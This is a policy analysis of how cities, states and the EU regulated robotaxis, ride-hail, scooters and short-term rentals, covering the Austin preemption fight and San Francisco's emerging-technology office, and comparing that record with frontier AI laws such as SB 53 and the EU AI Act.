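Waymo's cars had an estimated 135 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. But nearly half of those miles were driven without passengers, and some would not have been driven at all without Waymo. If people had driven only the 32.3 million passenger miles, they would have had about 90 injury crashes, 53 more than Waymo. The reduction would be smaller still if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. The benefit is still substantial and would grow with the fleet, though most of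 these injuries are minor.

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote the studies. Anyone can check Waymo's crash count, since federal rules require companies to report crashes, but the benchmark for human drivers depends more on judgement, particularly about how many minor injuries go unreported. Even so, an error in the benchmark would have to be very large to eliminate an 80 percent gap.

Deaths are too rare to measure this way. At the national average of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 61.5 million miles, so the claim that robotaxis save lives is inferred from serious injuries. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

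The studies cover four warm cities, so their results may not hold in Minneapolis or Boston, where snow covers the lane markings. The data come almost entirely from ordinary streets, so they don't address the DMV's concern about freeways. They also don't count incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

The results apply only to Waymo. Cruise also published a comparison in 2023, before the October crash, reporting that its cars had roughly two-thirds fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. A regulator that accepted that average as proof of safety would not have known how the cars would behave after hitting someone, or how honestly the company's executives would report it.

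Opponents of local control also suspect that it would protect incumbents, and they have good evidence. San Diego's transit system regulates the city's taxis, and the challenge to Waymo began in its taxi advisory committee. At a committee meeting, council member Sean Elo-Rivera objected that Waymo threatened the livelihoods of taxi and delivery drivers (Times of San Diego, 2025). The transit system then told the CPUC that Waymo would harm the taxi industry. The Teamsters backed SB 915, and supporters of the Minneapolis rules cited jobs. By contrast, the groups that wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo's expansion included organisations of blind people, cyclists' groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several chambers of commerce.

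Protecting drivers is a legitimate aim for a city, and ride-hail showed how badly they can fare when nobody represents them. A council that wants to protect their incomes could use a pay standard, a fee on robotaxi trips or support for drivers who lose work, but it should say that this is the goal. Calling the policy a safety measure invites a comparison with human drivers on safety, where robotaxis do best.

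The evidence weighs against letting each city decide whether a company with Waymo's record on ordinary streets may operate there, but not against giving cities trip data, fees to cover their costs and some control over where cars stop and wait, because none of these would keep a safe service out. The state left most of them out of its 2026 rules.

### Scoring the wave

| Test | California's state agencies | City governments |
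|---|---|---|
| Timing | Good: rules for driverless cars four years before paid rides | Early preparation in several cities, but few binding rules |
| Data | Poor on stalled cars until 2026, better since | Poor: companies share data mostly by choice |
| Enforcement | All or nothing until April 2026, good since | Emergency closures in California, and permits in New York |
| Revision | Good but slow: the 2026 rules correct failures from 2023 | Little to revise without rules of their own |
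| Results | Probably fewer injuries, with repeated obstruction and freeway failures | San Francisco and San Diego got neither the say nor the protection they asked for |

California's record on robotaxis looks better than its record on ride-hail in every row of the table. The same utilities commission was involved in both, which suggests that regulators may have learned from ride-hail. But the DMV did most of the regulating of robotaxis, and its 2026 rules trace back to Cruise and to San Francisco's complaints about stalled robotaxis rather than to Uber.

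The lessons of ride-hail are easier to find among city officials, but most of them lack the authority to apply those lessons. Even with authority, good intentions would not have been enough. When Minneapolis's council had a chance to write rules before launch, it required a person in every car. The tools that had worked for scooters, such as a permit with a data requirement and a penalty that grows with each failure, appeared instead in a state motor vehicle department's regulations.

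## State preemption and what companies learned

Few American cities ever had authority over robotaxis. Many had authority over ride-hail until state legislatures took it away, usually because the companies pressed them to. This preemption has blocked learning more than any other obstacle from outside the regulator. A city writes a rule for a new technology and starts to find out whether it works. The company then lobbies the state legislature, which passes its own law, and the city can no longer use what it found. Other cities in the state can't try the rule either, so nobody learns whether it was a good one.

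Preemption is legally simple. Texas gives home rule to cities with more than 5,000 residents, but the legislature can override any local rule by passing a conflicting law (Texas A&M Transportation Institute, *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates*, 2017).

### Austin, 2014 to 2017

UberX and Lyft launched illegally in Austin in the first half of 2014, and by that autumn the city had legalised them under temporary rules. *Uber State Interference* (2018) describes what followed. Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues wrote the report for the National Employment Law Project (a workers' advocacy group) and an allied network.

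The Austin council's permanent ordinance treated ride-hail much like taxis. Companies and drivers needed city permits, and drivers could work no more than 12 hours in 24 and had to pass a fingerprint background check, a requirement Uber and Lyft resisted wherever a city proposed it. Uber added a "Kitchen" option to its app, named after council member Ann Kitchen, which offered riders a horse and buggy. Uber and Lyft then spent $8.6 million on a ballot measure to replace the ordinance. On May 7, 2016, voters kept the council's version, and two days later both companies stopped operating in Austin.

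A state senator announced a ride-hail bill the day after the vote. Two such bills died in committee in March 2017, but a third, HB 100, passed with 26 Uber lobbyists working on it. Austin's mayor and representatives of Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio testified against it. The governor signed it on May 29, 2017 (Ballotpedia, *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*), and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin that day. HB 100 replaced 20 cities' ordinances with a single state licence and dropped the fingerprint check, the limit on hours and the fees that cities might have spent on enforcement.

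The ordinance was a weak example of regulatory learning, since the council had borrowed its main requirement from taxis. The companies also had a reasonable objection, because fingerprinting slows the recruitment of part-time drivers and the arrest records it searches often don't show how a case ended. But Austin was in a good position to find out who was right. Other apps, including a local non-profit called RideAustin, accepted the rule and carried passengers for a year, while many Texas cities had no such rule. Researchers could have compared Austin with those cities, but the state law overrode its rule.

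### Counting the states

| Count | States with any ride-hail law | States overriding some or all local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues, August 2016 | 34 | Some of the 34 |
| Texas A&M Transportation Institute, May 2017 | 45 | 37 |
| Borkholder and colleagues, January 2018 | 48 | 41 |

The last two counts differ partly because of their dates. Texas enacted HB 100 thirteen days after the institute published its count, and Alaska and Connecticut also passed laws that year. The definitions also differ, since Borkholder and colleagues include laws that override local rules only by implication. They oppose preemption, which gave them some reason to count generously, but a university institute reached nearly the same total eight months earlier.

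Both counts combine mild overrides with severe ones, which matters more for learning than the gap between 37 and 41. New York's 2017 law opened the rest of the state to ride-hail but left New York City's licensing system in place, so the city could adopt its pay floor the next year. California's override was more severe. Under Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020 after a company campaign that cost more than $200 million, the state "occupies the field" of app-based drivers' pay. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. Los Angeles could therefore study New York's pay formula but not adopt it.

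### Why companies preferred the state capital

Uber and Lyft wanted the law to treat their drivers as independent contractors, and states mostly decide that question. State legislators also knew less about taxis than city officials did. Disability groups, drivers' organisations and others who followed the subject closely had contacts at city hall but seldom in the state capital.

The companies also often supplied the text of the law. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where conservative legislators and companies draft model laws together, circulated a ride-hail bill in 2014, and parts of its wording appeared in many states. Borkholder and colleagues also obtained emails in which a Florida senator's staff sent Uber a first draft and called it "our Uber language". Their report is openly hostile to the companies, but the emails are good evidence.

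The researchers could find no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida and Texas at which anyone raised the drivers' employment status. Alaska's labour department told Uber in 2015 that it must pay into workers' compensation as an employer, but in 2017 the legislature declared that drivers were not employees. A legislature can override what a state agency has learned, as it can with a city.

### Scooters, rentals and driverless cars

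State legislatures did not treat every technology alike.

| State | Ride-hail | Short-term rentals | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2017: state licence replaces city rules | No general override, though a court struck down part of Austin's ban in 2019 | 2017: cities may not regulate them |
| Florida | 2017: no local permits or fees | 2011: no new local restrictions; 2014: cities may regulate but not ban | 2019: no local taxes, fees or rules |
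| Arizona | 2015: state law | 2016: cities may not ban them; partly reversed in 2019 and 2022 | 2015 and 2018: governor's orders allow them; state law in 2021 |
| Tennessee | 2015: state law | 2018: protects existing owners from new bans | 2015: cities may not ban them; broader override in 2017 |

Cities in all four states ran their own scooter permits. Florida is the most useful comparison, because in 2019 the same legislature barred cities from regulating driverless cars and passed a scooter law that left them free to regulate scooters. Scooters stand on city sidewalks, where voters trip over them and complain to officials, so state legislators gain little by taking over their regulation. Scooter companies were also much smaller than Uber and had no large group of drivers to mobilise. Cities therefore had several years to revise their scooter rules, which probably explains much of why the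 scooter record looks better than the ride-hail one.

Arizona's rental law shows what can happen when a state acts before it has much evidence. The 2016 law, which Airbnb supported, stopped cities from banning short-term rentals or regulating them as a separate use of a home. Investors then bought houses to rent to tourists, and towns such as Sedona complained of parties next door and a shortage of homes for local workers. In 2019 the legislature allowed cities to require a contact from owners and to penalise owners for nuisances. In 2022 it allowed cities to license rentals and suspend a licence after repeated violations, but it did not grant the power to cap the number of rentals that Sedona had wanted.

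Several states limited cities' power over driverless cars before cities had any experience to learn from. Tennessee, Texas and Florida had all done so before Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Paid driverless rides reached Austin in March 2025, nearly eight years after Texas had barred the city from regulating them. Later that year, Austin's school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when school buses run. Waymo declined, and the city had no power to require it. Waymo issued a software recall that December, after federal regulators had opened an investigation.

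### The federal bills

Congress may limit the states in turn. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill, would require each manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. No state or city could then ban the system "in whole or in part" or require reports of serious crashes, which would go to a federal database instead. States and cities could still set traffic laws and insurance rules, register vehicles and manage congestion.

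The bill's crash clause covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or end with a tow. Washington, D.C., now requires notice of any robotaxi crash within 12 hours. Read literally, the bill would let the city keep requiring quick reports of minor bumps and stalled cars but not of a crash that put somebody in hospital, for which the federal deadline is 30 days, or longer if the company hears of the crash late. It's also unclear whether a state permit such as California's counts as a partial ban, and the courts would probably have to decide.

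A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, had withdrawn her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). By late November it had moved no further, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a road funding bill that would create a safety-case rule for trucks and confirm that federal law overrides state truck safety rules (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The full House had still not voted on it in November. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, has said he won't start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

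Cities have begun to lobby Congress themselves. San Francisco's leaders backed a bill to set national standards for how robotaxis behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of local rules raises costs and slows useful services. This is clearly true for drivers. A Texan who took a passenger from San Antonio to Austin and wanted a fare home could have needed permits from both cities, two background checks and a car that met two sets of standards. Large urban areas contain dozens of municipalities, and few passengers know which one they are in. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) makes the same argument about state rules for driverless cars, as do supporters of a federal override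 of state AI laws.

The cost to companies of complying with different local rules is less certain. Borkholder and colleagues point out that Uber can change the price of a ride every few minutes, so it can presumably keep track of each city's rules. The Texas institute found no clear sign that local rules had slowed ride-hail's growth nationally. But different rules would be harder on a small rival without Uber's legal staff, so uniform rules may help competition.

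Local protectionism is the better argument for state preemption. San Francisco kept taxis scarce for decades, and the robotaxi disputes in San Diego and Minneapolis had a good deal to do with drivers' jobs. A state legislature answers to passengers and suburban commuters as well as to the taxi trade, so it may judge more fairly whether to allow a new service.

A uniform rule can also be strict. In 2016, Massachusetts passed a ride-hail law that added a second background check, run by the state. In the first round, about 8,200 of some 71,000 drivers failed, although all had passed the companies' own checks. Uber and Lyft replied that state law limited how far back their checks could look. Even so, the result suggests that who runs the check may matter as much as whether it uses fingerprints. No single city could have produced a result on that scale.

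None of this justifies removing every local power. Data requirements and street fees don't keep ride-hail companies out, and they wouldn't keep out robotaxi companies either. The state could also set a minimum and let cities add to it, as Borkholder and colleagues recommend. HB 100 took away the city's permits, standards and fees all at once. Minnesota was more careful. It replaced Minneapolis's pay rule with its own, so the policy survived even though the city lost its authority.

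### Do companies learn faster?

There are good reasons to expect companies to learn from one city to the next. By 2016 Uber had dealt with hundreds of councils and could reuse whatever worked, while each council dealt with Uber's arrival only once. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states that year. It could also reuse its software anywhere. A tool called Greyball identified officials who were trying to catch its drivers and refused them rides. In Portland, Oregon, a city audit found that during 16 days of illegal operation the company tagged 16 officials' accounts and turned down 29 ride requests from enforcement officers.

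The companies' change of method after Austin also looks like learning. They lost a citywide vote there, and four years later they put a statewide measure, Proposition 22, to California's voters and won. Peter May would call this political learning, and the companies have been quicker at it than the cities.

Companies have been much slower to learn how to work with regulators. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars, with safety drivers, on the streets of San Francisco without the test permit the state required. California's motor vehicle department revoked the cars' registrations within a week. Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly welcomed them. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, and Ducey suspended the company's testing eight days later. Launching first had worked for ride-hail, and Uber kept doing it after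 conditions changed, the company's version of a competency trap. Bird made the same mistake with scooters in March 2018.

In *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy*, a policy paper on robotaxis published in spring 2026, Uber admits to "our share of mistakes" in its early dealings with cities. It concedes that robotaxis will leave many drivers with less work, may serve rich neighbourhoods first, and could fill city centres with empty cars. To address the last problem, it suggests that cities consider congestion charges and standards for how much of the time cars carry passengers, though in 2019 it sued to overturn New York's limit on empty driving.

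These admissions also serve Uber's interests, however. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now wants robotaxis and human drivers to share its app. Every problem in the paper is worse for a company such as Waymo that can run without drivers. In New Jersey, an Uber lobbyist circulated language that would have required human drivers to handle 85 percent of rides for three years on any platform offering driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* called the plan attempted "regulatory capture". Uber may be right about the problems even if it is using them against a competitor. Its figure that one robotaxi does the work of about four drivers in California needs independent checking.

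The industry's old method of winning in state capitals has also become less effective. Robotaxi bills have failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, and unions opposed them in many states. Harry Hartfield, Uber's head of autonomous vehicle policy, told Axios in *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* that "we keep trying the same thing, and it hasn't worked". Drivers' unions had watched ride-hail companies win in state capitals, so it makes sense that they were ready there this time. In November 2026, a Washington, D.C., bill to license driverless fleets and tax them by the mile stalled in committee amid questions about jobs (Collins 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

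### Did the states learn?

Arizona's legislature learned from its experience with short-term rentals. It changed its law twice in response to what towns reported, though this took six years and towns had to plead for powers they would have had from the start without state preemption. Texas has also revised its approach to driverless cars. Its 2017 law required little beyond insurance, a recording device and compliance with traffic law. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which can suspend or restrict a service that endangers the public. California's 2026 robotaxi rules are a third case.

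There is much less evidence of learning on ride-hail. The state laws spread in about four years, many from similar drafts. This was policy diffusion, with little sign that legislators had looked at results elsewhere. There is even less evidence of learning from one technology to the next. Texas overrode its cities on ride-hail and driverless cars in the same session, before it could have known how either override would turn out. Arizona had already seen trouble with its rental law when it passed its driverless-car law in 2021, but the two subjects went through different committees and agencies, and nothing in the public record connects them.

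## Staff, offices and networks that carry lessons forward

City departments can fail to pass a lesson to one another as easily as Arizona's legislative committees did, and years can separate one technology from the next. A city can keep a lesson through written rules, long-serving staff, a standing office or a network with other cities, though any of these can fail to preserve it.

### What a written rule keeps

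Written rules have the best record so far. San Francisco adapted a bicycle permit for scooters within weeks, and Vienna had to change almost nothing. *Drivers of Policy Transfer* (Heller, 2021), a master's thesis that draws on eight interviews, describes the Vienna case. After dockless bikes had cluttered the city's pavements, Vienna issued an ordinance in 2018 that limited each company to 1,500 bikes and required it to remove badly parked ones. When scooters appeared at the end of that year, officials classed them as bicycles, so the ordinance covered them at once. Vienna could decide this for itself because it is also one of Austria's nine states, which carry out national traffic law.

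Officials had written the old ordinance with parked bikes in mind. It limited the number of scooters but did little about other problems, such as speeding. By October 2019 the city had received about 1,000 complaints, and police had opened around 1,600 cases for speeding, drunk riding and similar offences. Officials then announced nine more measures, including automatic slow zones and no-parking areas in the companies' apps.

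City rules seldom record the reasons behind them, so cities depend on staff to remember them. The Los Angeles officials who worked on scooters had watched Uber arrive a few years earlier. But staff leave or move to other work. American cities mostly pay for robotaxi work out of general funds and borrow people from other projects, according to NACTO's 2026 guide, so remembering what happened last time is often nobody's main job.

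### San Francisco tries to build a memory

San Francisco made the most deliberate attempt to fix this. In April 2018, when unlicensed scooters were on the city's sidewalks, the Board of Supervisors asked the city administrator, Naomi Kelly, to convene a working group on emerging technology. Supervisor Norman Yee had been pressing the issue since 2017, when he tried to ban sidewalk delivery robots after companies tested them without permits.

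Anyone could join San Francisco's Emerging Technology Open Working Group. It held five public meetings between July and November 2018, for which 477 people signed up, and staff interviewed 59 people and studied 28 cities and other organisations. The city's *Final Report of the Emerging Technology Open Working Group* (January 2019) found that regulation was often reactive and that cities shared few of the lessons they had learned. Participants were probably friendlier to technology than the average resident. When a survey asked whether technology could have a positive effect on their community, all 60 who answered gave it at least four out of seven.

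Officials from other cities told San Francisco's staff that each new device needs its own permit or pilot, but that the procedure for setting one up stays much the same. This is the best argument for a standing office, because a city can settle in advance who will test a new device, against what criteria, and who will decide afterwards, even though it can't know what the device will be.

The report laid out such a procedure in five stages. A company would approach a single "front door", which would decide whether a limited trial was worthwhile. Before the pilot began, the city would agree its terms and name the agency that would issue any permanent permit. An evaluation would lead to a decision to go ahead or stop, and the chosen agency would then write the rules and review them periodically. Naming the agency early matters because a pilot with no agency responsible for it can end without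 a decision.

| Recommendation, January 2019 | What the law provided, December 2019 | What is visible since |
|---|---|---|
| A single "front door" for companies and the public | An office inside the Public Works department | A web page with one named contact |
| Better communication with residents | Notice of hearings for anyone who asks | A 20-day comment period in the application process |
| Safe tests with clear criteria | Pilots of up to 12 months, renewable once | No approved pilots listed on the page |
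| Help with writing rules after a test | A public report on each pilot and an annual report to the supervisors | No reports listed on the page |
| Forecasting with experts and other cities | A duty to "endeavor to create partnerships" | No visible part in a 2025 dispute over delivery drones |

### An office with little to do

The supervisors voted unanimously in December 2019 to create the Office of Emerging Technology. Yee, by then the board's president, said, "Our residents are not guinea pigs" (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

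But the office's remit was much narrower than the working group had discussed. The group's definition of emerging technology included new business models, and its examples ranged from ride-hail companies to artificial intelligence. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019) covers only physical objects on, above or below city property and public streets. It exempts anything that state or federal law independently authorises, and anything that falls wholly under the SFMTA, the port, the airport or a few other agencies with their own powers.

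None of the five waves would have gone through this office. Airbnb listings fall outside its scope because they are not objects on the street. The state licenses ride-hail and robotaxis, the SFMTA handles shared scooters and rental bikes, and privately owned e-bikes have no company to apply for a pilot. The supervisors could still have asked the office to collect and publish what the city had learned about services the office did not license.

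Within its small jurisdiction, the office could suspend a pilot, and companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. The reporting duties were the best part of the design. A company had to submit its data within 60 days of a pilot's end. The director then had 60 days to publish an independent evaluation recommending whether to allow, regulate or ban the technology. The office also had to tell the supervisors each year which permit programmes needed changing, including those of other agencies.

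Critics worried that the office would be too powerful, and Reason's *San Francisco Approves New Regulator of Emerging Technologies* objected to its "sweeping discretionary powers". The text of the law gives this objection some support. The director had to consider a technology's effect on the labour market, under principles that favoured inventions which support local jobs, so a company could have met every safety condition and still been refused approval. In practice, the office seems to have used its discretion very little.

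From the start, the office had no steady funding for the work that would have preserved lessons. Yee secured $250,000 for the office from the 2019–20 budget, SFBay reported, but after that, fees were supposed to cover its costs. An application cost $2,006, so the office would have needed about 125 a year to bring in $250,000, though it could also bill companies for extra staff time. San Francisco's most popular scooter permit round attracted twelve applications. Forecasting, research and annual reports earn no fees.

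The people behind the office also left quickly. In January 2020, weeks after the mayor signed the ordinance, federal agents arrested the Public Works director, Mohammed Nuru, who later pleaded guilty to fraud. The pandemic followed in March. Yee reached his term limit and left the board in January 2021, and Kelly resigned as city administrator at about the same time. That February the department had an acting director and an acting city engineer, according to San Francisco Public Works' *FY 2021-22 & FY 2022-23 Budget Overview* (2021).

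The office still exists in law, since its chapter remains in the San Francisco Administrative Code, but there is little sign that it is active. Its San Francisco Public Works web page explains how to apply but has nothing under "News". The only named contact is Patrick Rivera, whom the department's *Annual Report 2024-2025* lists as its engineering manager, so the office appears to be a side duty for him. It may have approved pilots that left no public trace, but if so, it still failed at its main duty under the ordinance, which was to record what each pilot taught.

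The name is now used by the City and County of San Francisco's *Emerging Technologies* division, part of the Department of Technology, which trains city staff to use AI tools and publishes guidelines for them. This work is useful, but it concerns technology the city uses itself.

### Robots that never left the test

San Francisco's handling of delivery robots is an example of what the office was supposed to prevent. Instead of Yee's ban, the Board of Supervisors passed a law in 2017 that lets companies use the robots on sidewalks only for testing. SFist (2019) reported that the delivery company Postmates got a permit in August 2019 to test three robots for 180 days. In January 2025 the city's form for such permits, San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025), still asked for the purpose of the "testing" and allowed no more than three devices.

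Serve Robotics, which grew out of the Postmates project, has about 2,000 robots in seven American cities. It still hopes to launch commercially in San Francisco, according to ABC7 News' *Your future delivery order in SF might be dropped off*. More than seven years of tests there have produced neither a commercial permit nor a ban. Some supervisors may have been content with that, because endless testing keeps the robots off the sidewalks without anyone having to vote for a ban. But without a decision, the city has never had to say what it learned from the tests.

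In 2025 the city was again unprepared, this time for drones. DoorDash planned to test delivery drones at its building in the Mission District, and the Planning Commission allowed it as "laboratory use". A Teamsters local appealed. In December the supervisors passed a rule requiring companies to get permission for outdoor research in that zone for the next 18 months, Local News Matters reported. The flights were to stay over DoorDash's own property, which probably put them outside the Office of Emerging Technology's jurisdiction. The rule's sponsor, Jackie Fielder, based her case largely on the loss of delivery jobs, much as councils elsewhere had done with robotaxis.

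Another San Francisco law from 2019 has lasted better. It requires city departments to get the supervisors' approval for the surveillance tools they use. An October 2025 compliance audit by the San Francisco Office of the Controller (2025) found that 31 older tools lacked approved plans. That is a poor result after six years, but the supervisors now know from the audit what is missing. The audit came from outside the departments that had to comply. Nobody has published anything similar about the technology office, which was supposed to report on itself.

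### What accident investigators have that cities lack

Aviation has kept its lessons better than cities have, largely because of how it investigates crashes. In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents but does not license airlines or pilots, so it can criticise the regulator without criticising itself. It has permanent investigators and can compel evidence. Courts may not admit its conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages. When the board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. San Francisco's office sat inside a department that issues sidewalk permits, began each evaluation from the company's own draft, and made recommendations that nobody had to answer. Cities could copy the independence and the duty to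 reply fairly cheaply, but not the agreement about what counts as failure. Everyone wants fewer plane crashes, but council members can read the same data from a scooter trial and disagree about whether the city needs more scooters or fewer.

### How rules travel between cities

A city that has kept no lessons from earlier technologies can draw on another city's experience. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms of policy diffusion. A city may learn from earlier adopters' results, compete with its neighbours for business, imitate a larger city, or act because a higher government forces it to. Learning and imitation can produce identical rules, as they may have done with scooters.

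In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tracked three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000, using a separate measure for each mechanism. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a local rule of the same kind, and imitation by whether the nearest larger city had adopted the rule. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The influence of a larger neighbour faded sooner than the other effects. Large cities were better at learning from others, while small cities were more prone to imitate.

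Their measure of learning is indirect. If many places adopt a rule and keep it, other places can reasonably infer that it is tolerable, but not that it works. Antismoking rules were also a favorable case for learning, because the evidence on tobacco was strong and much the same everywhere.

Early scooter rules had no such evidence behind them, so the spread of fleet caps looks more like imitation. Governments competed over driverless cars when Arizona's governor welcomed the test fleet that California had just turned away. States coerce cities most plainly when they preempt local rules.

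Networks help a city look beyond its largest neighbour. Vienna's officials compared approaches through the networks POLIS and Eurocities, and asked Lisbon and Tel Aviv directly about parking bays. A federal agency, AustriaTech, surveyed foreign rules and wrote guidelines for Austrian cities. By May 2021 Vienna had not adopted some of the main examples, such as the discounted fares that some American cities had negotiated. Officials told Heller that legal differences made copying hard even between Austrian cities. A network such as the Open Mobility Foundation avoids part of this problem by sharing a data format, which a city can adopt under almost any law.

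### Companies as carriers

The scooter companies had experience with more cities than any official did, and Vienna drew on that experience when it planned to choose its operators by tender. It asked companies that had won tenders in places such as Paris and London how those cities had set fleet sizes, run checks and regulated parking.

The companies had their own reasons to help. One told Heller that margins were too thin for a market with many competitors, so it urged cities to hold tenders, which shut most rivals out. Heller calls the companies brokers of ideas but doubts that they dictated Vienna's policy, since the city already had its ordinance and could wait. Vienna's Chamber of Commerce also cited foreign cities when it called for stricter rules. But the city had left pedestrian and cycling groups out of its main meeting with the companies in October 2019, so those groups had less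 chance to say what had gone wrong elsewhere.

Vienna had announced a scooter tender for early 2021. In the October 2020 election the Greens, whose deputy mayor had led the work on scooters, lost their place in the city government, and the tender was delayed. The 2018 ordinance stayed in force throughout, and the companies, whose staff did not change with the government, kept arguing for tenders.

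Company influence is probably greatest in places with few staff of their own. One scooter company told Heller that a smaller Austrian city had invited it to draft parts of the regulation. Shipan and Volden found that small cities were the most likely to imitate others, so a rule that a company helps write in one small city may spread to others without anyone having tested it.

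## Rules for frontier AI releases compared with the city record

Cities have had almost no part in regulating frontier AI models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, overrides local rules on the subject adopted since the start of that year, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Cities lose little from this because hardly any of them could test a model. The rules so far come from states and the European Union, while Congress is still debating its own. Officials in these governments started in much the same position as city officials when Uber arrived, because the product had already reached millions of people and the companies held nearly all the information about it.

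### What the laws require, and when

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must review the framework at least once a year.

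The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) sets out the timetable for the other duties. A company must publish a report on each new model no later than its release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

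The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred some releases outright (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the bar on releases, but it kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

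The EU's AI Act contains the closest existing equivalent to SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| | Binding from | Before or at release | After release | Power to stop a release |
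|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a risk framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | Publish a risk framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold; assess and reduce its risks | Report serious incidents; keep the assessment current | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

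None of the three laws requires outside approval before a release. A company can meet California's reporting duty by publishing the document on the morning a model comes out, which leaves no time for anyone to read it first. When San Francisco licensed scooters, officials scored each application before the company could put any on the street. Only the EU routinely learns of a model before release, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training.

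The score on the timing test depends on which launch counts as the start. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the EU's duties took effect after 32 months and SB 53's after 37, and New York's will take effect after 49. California took 15 months to regulate ride-hail, and San Francisco took 11 weeks to regulate scooters. But the models of 2022 could do little of the harm these laws address. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials in Washington changed their tone only after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Counting from that announcement, SB 53 took effect about three months early, which is better timing than for any of the city technologies except robotaxis.

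The United States had an earlier federal rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 because the presidency had changed hands, without a review of whether the reports had been useful, so the government learned little from either the rule or its removal.

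Penalties are also higher in the EU than in the states. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU can fine up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $15 million for the same company and $300 million for one with revenue of $10 billion. Neither state issues AI companies permits that it could withdraw, whereas permits finally gave California some control over Uber.

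### The three federal bills

None of the three major proposals before Congress has become law. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists three Democratic and three Republican sponsors. The bill would require companies to disclose risks, report incidents and accept independent audits. The July version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.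 Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have to judge danger without a published limit that companies must not exceed.

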